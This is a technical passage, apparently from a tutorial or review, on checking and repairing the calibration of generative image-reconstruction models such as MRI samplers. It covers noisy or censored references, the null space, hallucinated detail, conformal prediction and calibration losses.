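The checker takes the 10% and 50% from the large unpaired collections and needs pairs only to estimate s. The table gives the approximate number of pairs needed for a given 95% margin of error if the true lesion rate is 10% for both types.

| Margin of error | Random type A patients | Patients with a lesion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 140 | 15 |
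| 2 percentage points | 860 | 100 |
| 1 percentage point | 3,500 | 380 |

Measuring a coverage of about 90% does need a random sample, and the numbers for random patients apply here too. Patients who already have both scans are often sicker than the rest, so the checker should compare their inputs with the full collection before relying on them. The sample must also be large enough to catch rare failures. By the same arithmetic as for missed modes, 59 random paired scans without an added or removed lesion rule out a failure rate above 5% at 95% confidence, and about 300 rule out one above 1%.

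## When the truth is only partly observed or noisy

Often each input has its own reference, but the reference is flawed. For example, a full scan contains noise, cloud hides part of a satellite image, or a study ends before some patients relapse. The checks for one observed outcome per input still work if the checker can apply the same flaw to the model's samples.

### Noise in the reference

Suppose the true outcomes for an input have a standard deviation of 1, and the reference is one of those outcomes plus independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1. The reference then has a standard deviation of √2 and falls inside a perfect model's 90% interval only 75.5% of the time, so the model looks overconfident. A model whose spread is 41% too wide would have 90% coverage.

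The remedy is to add simulated noise to each draw before computing ranks or coverage. The perfect model's draws then have the same distribution as the reference, and its coverage returns to 90%. This works only if the noise model is right. The perfect model's coverage is 81% if the checker assumes half the real noise level, and 99% if the checker assumes twice the real level.

Noise makes errors harder to detect, even when the noise model is right. The table shows how noise affects the check of a model with half the true spread, and how many cases the checker needs to detect the error with 80% power at the 5% level.

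| Standard deviation of the noise | Coverage of the 90% interval | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 15 |
| 1 | 81% | 100 |
| 3 | 88.6% | 3,900 |

The noise in the reference must also be independent of the noise in the input. Researchers often simulate a fast MRI scan by deleting Fourier coefficients from a full one, so the remaining coefficients have the same noise in the input and the reference. A faithful model's draws for such a coefficient scatter around its recorded value. The reference is exactly that value, so it lands near the middle of the draws every time, and the model looks underconfident. Ranking only the deleted coefficients avoids this.

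### Scores that allow for noise

Proper scoring rules have the same problem. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that noise in the reference generally favours forecasts that are too wide, and that adding noise from the same distribution to the forecast makes a proper score proper again. In the example, the faithful model has a worse expected CRPS against the noisy reference (0.818) than the model that is 41% too wide (0.798). With noise added to the draws, the faithful model scores better (0.798) than the wide one (0.807). *Properization* (2018) derives this noise-adjusted CRPS and shows that an earlier correction for observation error was not proper.

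Comparing scores between references of different quality requires an unbiased score, which has the same expected value as if the reference were perfect. Adding noise is not enough, because every model still scores worse against a noisier reference. *Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) compares two ways to build an unbiased score.

The first correction uses only the noise level. For the logarithmic score of a normal forecast, it subtracts the noise variance from the squared distance between the reference and the forecast's mean. The same subtraction corrects the squared error in the spread-to-error ratio.

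The second method averages the ordinary score over all the true values that are plausible given the noisy reference. This makes the score steadier. If the noise is as large as the true spread, a perfect forecast's score has one sixteenth of the variance it has under the first method. But the checker has to know the distribution of the true values, which is what the check is meant to test. If the true standard deviation is 1 and the checker assumes 0.5, the best-scoring model has a standard deviation of 0.53, so the first method is safer for checking a model's spread.

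### Predicting measurements that the model did not receive

A checker who has only undersampled scans can hold back part of each one:

1. Split the recorded coefficients into two sets and give the model only the first.
2. Apply the forward operator to each draw to predict the second set, and add simulated scanner noise.
3. Rank each recorded value among its predictions, or run a whole-image coverage test on the second set.

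In the two-pixel example, suppose a scanner records the sum, 10, and the first pixel, 4. The model receives only the sum and returns (5, 5), (3, 7) and (9, 1). Only one of these draws has a first pixel below 4, so the rank is 1.

Holding out some coefficients makes the problem harder than in normal use, because the model has less data to work with. A model that is calibrated with half of the coefficients may not be calibrated with all of them. The choice of held-out coefficients also matters, because at the highest frequencies the signal is often weaker than the noise, and then almost any model passes.

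Lee and Choi use the coefficients that the model did receive. They calculate each coefficient's standard deviation across the draws, then average it separately over recorded and unrecorded coefficients. DPS, one of the six samplers they tested, varied a great deal on recorded coefficients. Overwriting these with the scanner's values reduced the variation by a median factor of 16.5 across five types of brain scan. The method also measures variation in the unrecorded coefficients, but there is no target to compare it with.

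If the forward operator has no null space, as when the task is only to remove noise, the checker can even estimate the error of a reconstruction without the true image. For an image of n pixels with normal noise of variance σ², Stein's unbiased risk estimate of the squared error of a denoiser f is

‖f(x) − x‖² − nσ² + 2σ² · Σ ∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ

The last term corrects for how closely the output follows the noise. A denoiser that returns its input unchanged gets 0 − nσ² + 2nσ² = nσ², which is its true expected error. *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems* (2025) uses such estimates to set the size of a region around each reconstruction, and the regions had close to nominal coverage in a deblurring test. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) extends the method to photon-counting noise,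 using 900 images for calibration and 200 for testing.

Neither method uses a model's draws, but a checker can apply the error estimate to the average of the draws and compare the result with the draws' total variance. This gives a spread-to-error ratio without any true images. For a faithful model, the estimated error and the variance agree on average.

### What the null space hides

Suppose every scan records only the sum of the two pixels. The difference between the pixels has a standard deviation of 1 in one model's draws and 10 in another's. If both models predict the sum equally well, every test in measurement space gives them the same result. Holding out a repeat measurement doesn't help, because it is another sum. Tachella, Chen and Davies (2022) state in *Unsupervised Learning From Incomplete Measurements for Inverse Problems* that, in general, measurements from a fixed, incomplete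 forward operator give no information about its null space.

*Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering* (Bånkestad, Barman and colleagues, 2026) applies a model to X-ray measurements of paper as it absorbed water. At high humidity, the model inferred that the sizes of the cellulose fibrils had become more varied. When the researchers assumed that the sizes had not changed, it inferred that the fibrils had moved apart. Both explanations reproduced the measured curves about equally well.

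### When varied measurements help

Scans that record different things can together determine the distribution of images, even if no scan records a whole image. Suppose a third of patients have only the first pixel recorded, a third only the second and a third only the sum, and the variances are 1, 1 and 3. The covariance of the pixels is then (3 − 1 − 1)/2 = 0.5, so the variance of their difference, which no scan records, is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the pixels are jointly normal, the means and variances determine the whole prior, and Bayes' rule gives p(y|x) for every kind of scan. This assumes that the type of scan is unrelated to the anatomy, so the calculation fails if, say, sicker patients get the faster scan.

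Without the assumption of a normal distribution, these scans are not enough. Compare two populations, each with three equally common images:

- population A: (0, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 0)
- population B: (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1)

In both populations, each pixel is equally often 0, 1 or 2, and the sum is equally often 1, 2 or 3, so each of the three types of scan produces the same data for A as for B. But when the sum is 2, the image is always (2, 0) in population A and always (0, 2) in population B. A model that is perfect for one population is therefore wrong for every patient in the other whose sum is 2. Also recording the difference between the pixels would separate these two populations, but Tachella and colleagues show that no finite number of incomplete operators can identify every possible distribution.

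They also prove a positive result for images that have a simple structure. If k numbers are enough to describe any possible image of n pixels, and there are G operators that each record m values, then

m > k + n/G

is enough to identify the set of possible images, for almost every choice of operators. With 16,384 pixels, four operators and k = 1,000, each scan must record more than 5,096 values. "Almost every" allows exceptions. The three types of scan above satisfy the inequality, with k = 0 because there are only three separate images, and still fail. The theorem also identifies which images are possible, not how common they are. Getting from one to the other assumes that each measurement fits only one possible image, in which case there is no spread left to check.

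In *SFBD-OMNI*, Lu, Yu and Lo (2025) list kinds of corruption that in principle still allow the distribution of clean images to be recovered, such as adding normal noise of known strength or hiding each pixel independently at random. They stress that this does not guarantee recovery in practice. If the noise has three times the standard deviation of the outcome, it takes hundreds of thousands of cases to tell outcomes that are always −1 or +1 from normally distributed outcomes with the same mean and variance. In their experiments, as few as 50 clean images helped considerably.

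Clean images matter even more when the null space is never recorded. Lu and colleagues give the example of grey photographs of faces, which can teach a model the structure of faces but not their colours. Some methods reviewed in *DiffEM* (2025) learn a prior from corrupted data by expectation maximisation. They draw plausible clean images under the current prior, retrain the prior on them and repeat. If only the sum of two pixels is recorded, this procedure never changes the distribution of their difference for a given sum. The final prior keeps the starting guess for that distribution, so it cannot serve as a reference for the difference.

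An assumption about symmetry can sometimes replace the missing measurements. *Normalization-equivariant Diffusion Models* (2025) learns from a single incomplete operator by assuming that shifted or rotated images are as plausible as the originals. For MRI, only the rotations help, because they move recorded Fourier coefficients into the gaps. Shifting an image changes the phase of each coefficient but leaves the same ones unrecorded. *Self-Supervised Conformal Prediction with Equivariant Bootstrapping for Image Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses symmetry to build uncertainty regions without true images. Any conclusion about the null space that rests on symmetry depends on that assumption, which does not fully hold for heads and knees because they do not appear in scans at every angle.

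### Missing outcomes

Some cases have no outcome at all, for example because a patient skipped the follow-up scan. If the chance of observing the outcome depends only on the input, the observed outcomes at each input still follow p(y|x), and a faithful model passes. An unfaithful one may pass too. Suppose small and large lesions are equally common, and a model's 90% intervals cover 95% of outcomes for small lesions and 75% for large ones. The true average is 85%. If 90% of patients with small lesions return but only 30% of those with large lesions do, the observed coverage is

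(0.9 × 95% + 0.3 × 75%) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 90%

and the model looks calibrated. Weighting each observed case by one over its chance of being observed restores 85%. Each large lesion then counts three times as much as a small one, so the result is noisier.

Weights based on the input cannot correct for missing outcomes if the chance of observing an outcome depends on the outcome itself. Suppose patients always return when their lesion has grown more than the median for their input, but only half the time otherwise. Two thirds of the observed outcomes are then above a faithful model's median, so the model looks biased towards small lesions. Without knowing why outcomes are missing, the checker can only give bounds on coverage. A quarter of the outcomes are missing in this example, so if 90% of the observed outcomes fall inside the model's intervals, the coverage over all patients could be anywhere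 from 67.5% to 92.5%.

When part of the true image is missing, an evaluator can hide the same part of every sample and score the rest. This is valid if the location of the gap does not depend on what it hides. Clouds over a flood map may break that condition, since they often come with the rain that causes flooding.

### Follow-up that ends early

Some outcomes are known only to exceed a limit, which is called right censoring. For example, if a patient leaves a study after two years without a relapse, the relapse happens later than that or never. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) censors the forecast at the same limit before scoring it, replacing any later draw with the limit. Draws of 1, 1.5, 4 and 9 years become 1, 1.5, 2 and 2, and their CRPS against the recorded 2 years is 0.16. Treating the two years as the relapse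 time would give 0.97, mostly because of the draws of 4 and 9 years, which may well be right.

Rank histograms also work if the draws are censored in the same way as the outcome. In the example, the outcome ties with the two draws that were censored to 2, so breaking the tie at random gives it a rank of 2, 3 or 4. For a patient who relapsed, you don't need to know when follow-up would have ended, because censoring draws that fall after the relapse doesn't change its rank.

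Scores do need information about when patients leave the study. Suppose 40 of 100 patients relapse at one year and the rest never do, and half of each group would leave the study at 18 months. After two years, the study has recorded 40 relapses and 30 patients are known not to have relapsed, so the relapse rate appears to be 57% instead of 40%. Early relapses are overrepresented because the study records them even in patients who would have left before two years. Jonkers and colleagues therefore weight each relapse by the share of patients still under observation at two years, divided by the share at the time of the relapse. Here the weight is 0.5, so the 40 relapses count as 20 against 30 patients without one, which gives the correct rate of 40%.

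The weights must be the same for every model. The scores from Jonkers and colleagues ranked the true distribution first of five in all four simulated settings. Older scores that recalculated the adjustment from each model's own forecast sometimes ranked it second, and in one setting three of them ranked it last.

All of this assumes that, for a given input, the time follow-up ends is unrelated to the time of the event. Jonkers and colleagues predicted kidney injury in intensive care, where follow-up ended when patients left or died. The assumption is doubtful there, since patients often leave because they are recovering.

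Censored data also have a kind of null space, since a study that follows everyone for two years cannot be used to test a five-year forecast. Jonkers and colleagues showed this effect using simulated data with ten event times per case, which let them compare against the complete times.

| Model | Score on censored times | Score on complete times |
|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 1.31 | 9.46 |
| Trained with the censored score | 1.34 | 14.26 |
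| Trained on complete times | 1.61 | 10.01 |

The model trained with the censored score is almost as good as the true distribution on censored times but far worse than the other model on complete times. No score computed from the censored data could show this gap between the two models.

### References that are themselves reconstructions

The "true" image in a dataset usually comes from software too, and the software's assumptions affect the check. Suppose a detail has a true standard deviation of 1, the fast scan does not record it, and a longer scan measures it with noise of standard deviation 1. If the longer scan is used directly as the reference, a perfect model's 90% interval covers it 75.5% of the time, as calculated above, so the model looks overconfident. If software first denoises the longer scan by returning the average of the plausible values, the reference has a standard deviation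 of 0.71. The same interval then covers it 98% of the time, and the model looks underconfident.

Drawing the reference at random from the plausible values, instead of averaging them, restores 90%, but only if the software's prior is right. If the model shares that prior, it will also share the prior's mistakes, and the check will miss them. The longer scan can also introduce errors. Tachella and Davies (2026) warn in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* that extended or repeated acquisitions can change the imaging process, so that the references differ from the data on which doctors will use the model.

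Weather forecasting shows how much the choice of reference can matter. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two common references for temperature, ERA5 and HRES-fc0, the starting state of the European Centre's high-resolution forecast. Both combine observations with a version of the same physics model. For 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 record-breaking heat values over land and HRES-fc0 contains 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both.

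The ranking of models changed with the reference. Against HRES-fc0, the AI model WeatherNext 2 had a 24% better Brier score than the physics-based IFS for record heat three days ahead. Against ERA5, the IFS was better at that range. In a test on 2020, an AI model trained only on ERA5 did worst against HRES-fc0 but better than the IFS against ERA5. Wessel and colleagues conclude that AI models inherit the biases of the dataset they learn from.

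WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than the IFS for records three days ahead when both were scored against 5,778 weather stations, whose readings the AI models had not trained on directly. These readings are not fully independent of the two references, which both use them, but they do not share the physics model's errors.

Wessel and colleagues also applied a Brier score corrected for observation error, which treats disagreements between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as random mislabelling of events. With this score, the AI models beat the IFS whichever dataset served as the truth. The correction is approximate because many of the disagreements are systematic. They cluster in mountains and along coasts, where HRES-fc0 has finer detail that a model trained on it also learns.

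## Using the checks in image reconstruction, and repairing a model that fails

A hospital that wants faster MRI scans can test a generative reconstruction model on full scans of its past patients. It deletes some of the Fourier coefficients from each scan and gives the model the rest as the input x. The full scan is the outcome y, with the allowance for noise described above.

### Planning the evaluation

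The hospital should first choose the quantity that its doctors will use, because a score over a whole image depends mostly on tissue that nobody will look at. *CUTE-MRI* (Fischer, Morshuis and colleagues, 2025) uses the volume of the cartilage behind the kneecap and the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood that the heart's left ventricle pumps out with each beat. For each patient, the method draws 20 images, outlines the anatomy in each with the same segmentation network and calculates the quantity from each outline. The 20 results are the model's distribution for that quantity. For a yes-or-no question, the probability is the share of draws in which the answer is yes, such as the share that contain a lesion or the share in which the outlines of a tumour and a vessel meet.

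The result also depends on where the true value comes from. If the hospital gets it by running the same network on the full scan, the check tests only the reconstruction. If a radiologist outlines the full scan instead, the comparison also includes the network's mistakes. The 20 draws don't reflect those mistakes, so even a faithful reconstruction model will look overconfident.

The next step is to split the data by patient, not by slice. Neighbouring slices of one knee look alike, so if a model trains on some of them, the others are an easy test. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) divides 2,188 knee images at random and does not mention keeping the slices of a knee together. Its results may therefore be a poor guide to how the method performs on a knee from a new patient.

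The hospital should then write down its checks and pass levels before it sees any results. With 100 test patients, the plan for cartilage volume and lesions might look like this:

| Question | Check | Pass level |
|---|---|---|
| Is the spread of volumes right? | coverage of the 90% interval | at most 13 patients outside |
| Is the interval narrow enough to use? | average width | below 0.5 cm³ |
| Are the lesion probabilities useful? | squared error of the probability | better than always giving the overall lesion rate |
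| Do the draws fit the scan? | variation in recorded coefficients | no more than the scanner's noise |

The limit of 13 misses allows for chance. Requiring at least 90 of the 100 volumes to fall inside would fail a perfect model 42% of the time. With the limit of 13, a perfect model passes 88% of the time, and a model with a true coverage of 80% passes 5% of the time. The 0.5 cm³ figure is the width at which Fischer and colleagues stop a knee scan.

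A model should have to pass every check, because a total score can hide a failure. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, scored five classifiers of kidney disease on eight preset criteria, each worth up to two points. The classifiers scored between 2 and 4 out of 16, and each received two of those points automatically because the code was published.

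### Coverage in recent imaging studies

*Interpretable Orthogonal Latent Diffusion with Scale-Selective Uncertainty for Medical Image Super-Resolution* (Jadhav and French, 2026) measured coverage for five diffusion models that sharpen brain MRI scans fourfold. The test used 2,130 slices from 186 scans, with 100 draws per slice. The paper's own model, Med-PODiff, describes each patch of 256 pixels with 128 numbers and generates those numbers instead of pixels.

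| Model | PSNR of averaged draws | Coverage at 50% | Coverage at 90% | Coverage at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-LDM | 25.3 | 40.7% | 86.1% | 90.8% |
| Full-field POD | 25.6 | 45.1% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
| PixelDiff | 25.7 | 44.4% | 86.2% | 91.2% |
| DiT | 25.8 | 46.9% | 91.6% | 96.1% |
| Med-PODiff | 26.7 | 47.6% | 90.3% | 94.5% |

These shortfalls are smaller than those of the diffusion samplers in the synthetic benchmarks. They may come partly from the common interpolation rule, under which a perfect model with 100 draws would cover 49.0%, 88.2% and 93.1%. By that standard, PixelDiff is only slightly overconfident at 90%, and Med-PODiff is slightly underconfident.

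The test is easier than clinical use in two ways. Jadhav and French made the blurred inputs by shrinking sharp images with a standard formula, whereas a real low-resolution scan has its own noise and contrast. They also pooled pixels, so the results don't cover whole structures or particular groups of patients.

Other studies report a spread without testing it. *TotalSynth* (2026) turns MRI scans into synthetic CT scans and reports how much the predictions vary between five networks and between mirrored versions of the input. It calls this variation only a lower bound on the total uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Residual Wavelet Diffusion for Ultra Low-Field MRI Super-Resolution* (2026) warns that a large spread in its uncertainty maps marks a poorly determined region, but a small spread does not show that the model has resolved the anatomy there.

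### Invented and missing detail

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) defines a hallucination as an important feature that a model wrongly adds or removes. It reproduces two examples from earlier work, a brain image with an extra fold and a knee image that omits a torn meniscus.

This definition suits models that return one image, but it is misleading for a set of draws. Suppose 10% of patients with a given fast scan have a tear. A faithful model then draws a tear 10% of the time, and 90% of those tears are drawn for patients who don't have one. Counting invented tears in single draws would therefore favour a model that never draws a tear, as squared error does. The check should instead compare the share of draws that show a tear with the share of patients with that scan who have one.

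*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) shows why one image can't be enough. It pastes realistic details into MRI images, chosen so that the simulated measurement hardly changes. A conventional network then loses the detail, returning almost the same image with and without it. Any method that returns one image must fail on one of the two cases. A generative model can return both versions, and a checker can use the same pasted images to see whether any draws contain the detail. The right proportion of draws with the detail still depends on how common it is among patients.

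Looking at the images is a poor substitute for such tests. *HalluGen* (2025) generates reconstructions with deliberate errors. When two experts tried to tell these from ordinary reconstructions, they were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A test against the recorded data would catch some of the errors, because their mismatch with the measurement is about seven times that of an ordinary diffusion sampler, but it would miss the others, which fit the measurement.

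If a full scan is available, a checker can locate the errors automatically. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) compares small patches of the output and the reference at each level of detail, and flags patches where the two stop agreeing at too coarse a level. In one sharpened CT image it found an invented spot that looked like plaque, and fat that the network had rendered as air. One of its flags appeared to be a false alarm. A flagged patch in a single draw is not yet evidence of a wrong spread, because faithful draws also differ from the reference. If the same false spot appears in every draw, the model is overconfident there.

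Jadhav and French estimate the risk without a reference. They split the variation between draws into a coarse and a fine part, and flag pixels where the fine part is large and dominates. Their score ranks a random pixel with a large fine-detail error above a random pixel without one about 91% of the time. This ranking helps a radiologist decide where to look, but like the correlations reported for unpaired translation models, it does not test whether the spread is the right size.

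### Conformal prediction, step by step

If a model's intervals fail the coverage check, conformal prediction is the simplest repair. It uses the errors on past patients to set the width of the interval for the next one. Fischer and colleagues found that their uncorrected intervals were poorly calibrated and fixed them this way. With 100 calibration patients who played no part in training, and a target of 90%, the steps are:

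1. For each patient, calculate the mean m and standard deviation s of the volumes in the draws.
2. Divide the error by the spread, |v − m|/s, where v is the true volume.
3. Sort the 100 scores and take number 91, because 0.9 × (100 + 1) = 90.9, rounded up. Call this value c.
4. For a new patient, report the interval from m − c·s to m + c·s.

If c is 2.4 and the new patient's draws have a mean of 3.1 cm³ and a standard deviation of 0.10 cm³, the interval runs from 2.86 to 3.34 cm³. For a faithful model with 20 draws and roughly normal volumes, c would be about 1.77, and the interval would run from 2.92 to 3.28 cm³. The larger c means the draws' spread is about a quarter too small or their mean is off.

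The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new patient could equally well have been any of the 101. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 101, so it is no higher than c with probability 91/101, or 90.1%. This holds whatever the model or the shape of the errors.

That 90.1% is an average over calibration sets as well as over patients. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) point out that a hospital has only one calibration set, and its coverage depends on which patients are in that set. For nine in ten calibration sets of 100 patients, the true coverage lies between about 85% and 94%. They therefore propose a guarantee for the single predictor in use. In this example, taking the 96th score instead of the 91st would give 97.6% confidence that the hospital's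 coverage is at least 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across types of patient. *ConRad* (2026) builds conformal intervals for numbers measured from segmented scans, and states that their coverage need not hold for every case or subgroup. Calibrating each group separately, as Azizi did for missing inputs, fixes this for groups chosen in advance.

### What conformal prediction leaves unrepaired

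Conformal prediction changes the interval but not the draws. A doctor who scrolls through the 20 images still sees overly similar pictures, and a missing kind of outcome is still missing. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction* points out that the coverage guarantee holds however poor the sampler is, because a worse sampler only leads to wider intervals. Good coverage after the correction is therefore no evidence that the draws match the true spread of outcomes.

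A hospital that needs several numbers also has to calibrate them together. Five separate 90% intervals with independent errors would all be right only 59% of the time. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction* puts the errors for all the numbers on a common scale and calibrates the largest one. It tested this on knee scans at eightfold acceleration, using 32 draws per scan and a classifier that estimates the probability of five abnormalities. For a target of 90%, all five intervals were right in 90.0% of cases, against 93.4% for a method that treats the errors as independent and so makes the intervals wider than necessary. An interval counts as right if it contains the classifier's estimate for the full scan, so the test doesn't check whether the knee actually has the abnormality.

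Stopping a scan early can also break the guarantee. Fischer and colleagues recalculate the interval as the scanner collects data, and stop once it is narrow enough. A patient whose interval is narrow by mistake therefore tends to stop early. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction* tested a protocol that calibrated each stage separately, and its coverage at the stage where it stopped fell short of the target. Calibrating all the stages jointly restored the coverage but made scans somewhat longer. With five stages, the crudest form of joint calibration is to use a 98% interval at each stage, which means taking the 99th score if there are 100 calibration patients.

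A change of hospital is the most serious problem, since the new patients are not exchangeable with the old ones. If errors at the new hospital are 50% larger relative to the draws' spread, the 90% interval covers only about 73% of patients. Eniolade calibrated prediction sets for kidney disease on patients from a hospital in India. The sets covered 80% to 98% of test cases from that hospital, but only 21% to 25% of 97 patients from Boston. This was a deliberately harsh test, because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 input variables and the disease was much rarer there.

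Imaging models can show the same weakness. *ACUS* (2026) predicts missing X-ray views in CT, with intervals meant to cover 90%. For views far from the recorded ones, a model trained on chest scans covered 84% when given dental scans because its intervals were wide, while a model trained on dental scans kept its narrow intervals when given chest scans and covered 59%.

One remedy gives more weight to the calibration patients who most resemble those at the new hospital. *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) applies it to volumes from 3D scans, but its 73 test cases were too few to tell two versions of the method apart, since chance alone moves a measured coverage near 90% by about 3.5 percentage points. Collecting full scans from 100 patients at the new hospital and repeating the four steps is more dependable.

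### Rescaling the spread

A developer can also widen the draws themselves by moving each one away from their average:

new draw = average + a × (draw − average)

The factor a comes from calibration cases. If all the draws fit a linear, noiseless measurement, the rescaled draws do too, because the differences between draws lie in the measurement's null space.

Rescaling works when the distribution of draws has the right shape but the wrong width. It fails when the draws differ in kind, such as when only some contain a lesion. Suppose one draw in ten has a lesion of brightness 1 and the others have brightness 0 at that location, so the average is 0.1. With a = 1.5, the lesion's brightness rises to 1.45 and the other nine draws get a faint dark mark of −0.05, but the lesion still appears in one draw out of ten. Rescaling also can't help a model that always returns the same image, because its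 draws have no spread.

In microscopy, rescaling intervals by a single factor has brought their coverage closer to the target. In *Physics-Informed Sequential Reconstruction of Scanning Probe Microscopy Images with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), 95% intervals covered 73.6% of pixels before rescaling and 91.9% after, on 54 cases kept apart from the 54 used for calibration. The factor can also be too large for some inputs. In *Uncertainty Aware AFM-IR Hyperspectral Cube Reconstruction via Convolutional-Attentive Conditional Neural Processes* (2026), the target coverage was 95.4%. Corrected coverage was about 95% when the model saw 1% of the data, but when it saw 0.1%, the correction raised coverage from 40–50% to about 99%. An MRI model that handles several scan speeds would need to be checked at each of them.

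### Calibrated guidance for diffusion samplers

When a sampler has the wrong spread because of a shortcut in the algorithm, it is better to remove the shortcut. The shortcut described earlier is to compute p(x|z), the probability of the measurement given the current noisy image z, from a single point or a normal distribution. *Calibrated Test-Time Guidance for Bayesian Inference* (Geyfman, Draxler and colleagues, 2026) proves that the single-point version is wrong for some z in nearly every useful case, and that more computing does not help. It also proves that multiplying the push towards the measurement by a constant, the usual guidance weight, does not give the intended posterior, even if the push is exact.

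Their alternative is to sample J clean images y₁ to y_J that could lie behind z, and to average over them:

p(x|z) ≈ (1/J) Σ p(x|yⱼ)

The estimate approaches the true value as J grows. One version of the method needs no derivatives of the forward operator. It steers the sampler towards an average of the candidates, each weighted by p(x|yⱼ).

With N steps and a full sampling run for each of J candidates, the method needs J·N(N − 1)/2 network evaluations. For ten candidates and 100 steps, that is 49,500 evaluations, compared with about 100 for an ordinary sampler. Geyfman and colleagues reduce this number by using networks that produce a clean image in one or a few steps.

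A small J brings back part of the problem. In the two-valued example, suppose the noisy image gives +1 a probability of only 2%, but the measurement clearly points to +1. There is an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) that ten candidates all miss +1, in which case the sampler gets no push toward it. Including +1 95% of the time takes about 150 candidates. Geyfman and colleagues report accurate posteriors on problems with known answers and a record PSNR for black hole images, though PSNR is evidence of accuracy, not of a correct spread.

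### Fine-tuning with a calibration loss

A model that maps measurements directly to images has no guidance to correct, but a developer can train it further. In November 2026, Remy and colleagues compared three losses for this purpose: the energy score, CRPS summed over pixels, and their own TARP-CvM. They tested on three problems:

- inverse scattering, in which the model recovers an image of cell nuclei from the waves they scatter
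- Navier–Stokes, in which it recovers the starting state of a swirling fluid from a later, coarser snapshot
- MRI, in which it recovers knee images from a quarter of the Fourier coefficients

They first trained a diffusion model for each problem with ordinary training. All three models were overconfident, with Mira scores between 0.51 and 0.61 instead of 2/3. Another 24,000 steps of ordinary training did not fix this. They then repeated the 24,000 steps with each loss added, using a 20-step sampler, and tested on 64 new cases with 32 draws each.

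The table compares each result with the model that had only the additional ordinary training. The last column is the PSNR of the averaged draws minus that of a single draw. By the decomposition given earlier, this difference should be about 2.9 decibels for a faithful model with 32 draws. It is smaller if the draws vary too little relative to the errors.

| Problem | Added loss | Mira consistent with 2/3 | Spread | PSNR of averaged draws | PSNR difference |
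|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | energy score | yes | −7% | +1.04 | 3.45 |
| | pixel CRPS | yes | −7% | +1.01 | 3.44 |
| | TARP-CvM | yes | +15% | −0.34 | 3.66 |
| Inverse scattering | energy score | no (0.53) | −2% | −0.07 | 1.51 |
| | pixel CRPS | no (0.57) | −2% | −0.08 | 1.53 |
| | TARP-CvM | yes (0.68) | +37% | −0.15 | 1.76 |
| MRI | energy score | no | +14% | +0.32 | 3.08 |
| | pixel CRPS | no | +18% | +0.28 | 2.82 |
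| | TARP-CvM | yes | +58% | −0.79 | 3.19 |

Only TARP-CvM brought Mira to the right level on all three problems. It lost 0.8 decibels on MRI, which means its squared error was about 20% larger.

On Navier–Stokes the scoring rules look like the better repair. Like TARP-CvM, they reached the right Mira score, but with narrower draws and a more accurate average. The PSNR difference was already 3.2 decibels before any repair, so the original model had enough spread overall, and its low Mira score probably came from errors in the mean. TARP-CvM still had a smaller average gap in its TARP curve (0.11 against 0.17 for the better scoring rule), but it was trained to reduce something close to that gap.

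The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the scoring rules on inverse scattering and MRI, because Remy and colleagues chose the weight of each loss on Navier–Stokes and reused it for these two problems, where a larger weight might have helped. Each training step also takes 1.4 to 2.7 times as long with TARP-CvM as with the scoring rules.

Whether the repair works can depend on the sampler's settings. When Remy and colleagues ran the repaired models with 100 or 500 steps instead of 20, the Mira score stayed at the right level on Navier–Stokes and inverse scattering. On MRI, it fell below that of the model without a calibration loss, whose score improved with more steps. They suggest that part of the training had compensated for the errors of a coarse 20-step sampler, which shrink as the steps get finer. A hospital should therefore treat the number of steps as part of the model, and repeat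 the checks if a software update changes that number.

### Judging the repair

A repair nearly always improves the statistic it was designed to improve, so the evidence that it worked has to come from a different statistic. Remy and colleagues show this with a simulated problem whose posterior is known. They trained a model for correct highest-density coverage, and it achieved this with the wrong mean and too wide a spread. As noted earlier, that combination of errors can pass the coverage test.

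They therefore judged TARP-CvM by Mira, which none of the methods optimises. Mira is closely related to TARP, however. The PSNR difference is less closely related, and it disagrees with Mira on inverse scattering. There the difference is 1.76 decibels, which means that the repaired draws have only about half the variance they should have given the size of the errors, even though Mira is 0.68. The average spread per pixel rose by 37%, but the total variance rose by only about 20%, so much of the added spread probably went to pixels that had varied little before.

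For the knee model, the best evidence would be the checks that the hospital wrote down at the start, on cartilage volumes and lesions that were not used in any calibration loss. These checks need new patients, because the 100 who revealed the original failure have already influenced the choice of repair. If those 100 were also used to set the conformal factor c, their intervals will contain at least 91 of the 100 volumes by construction.
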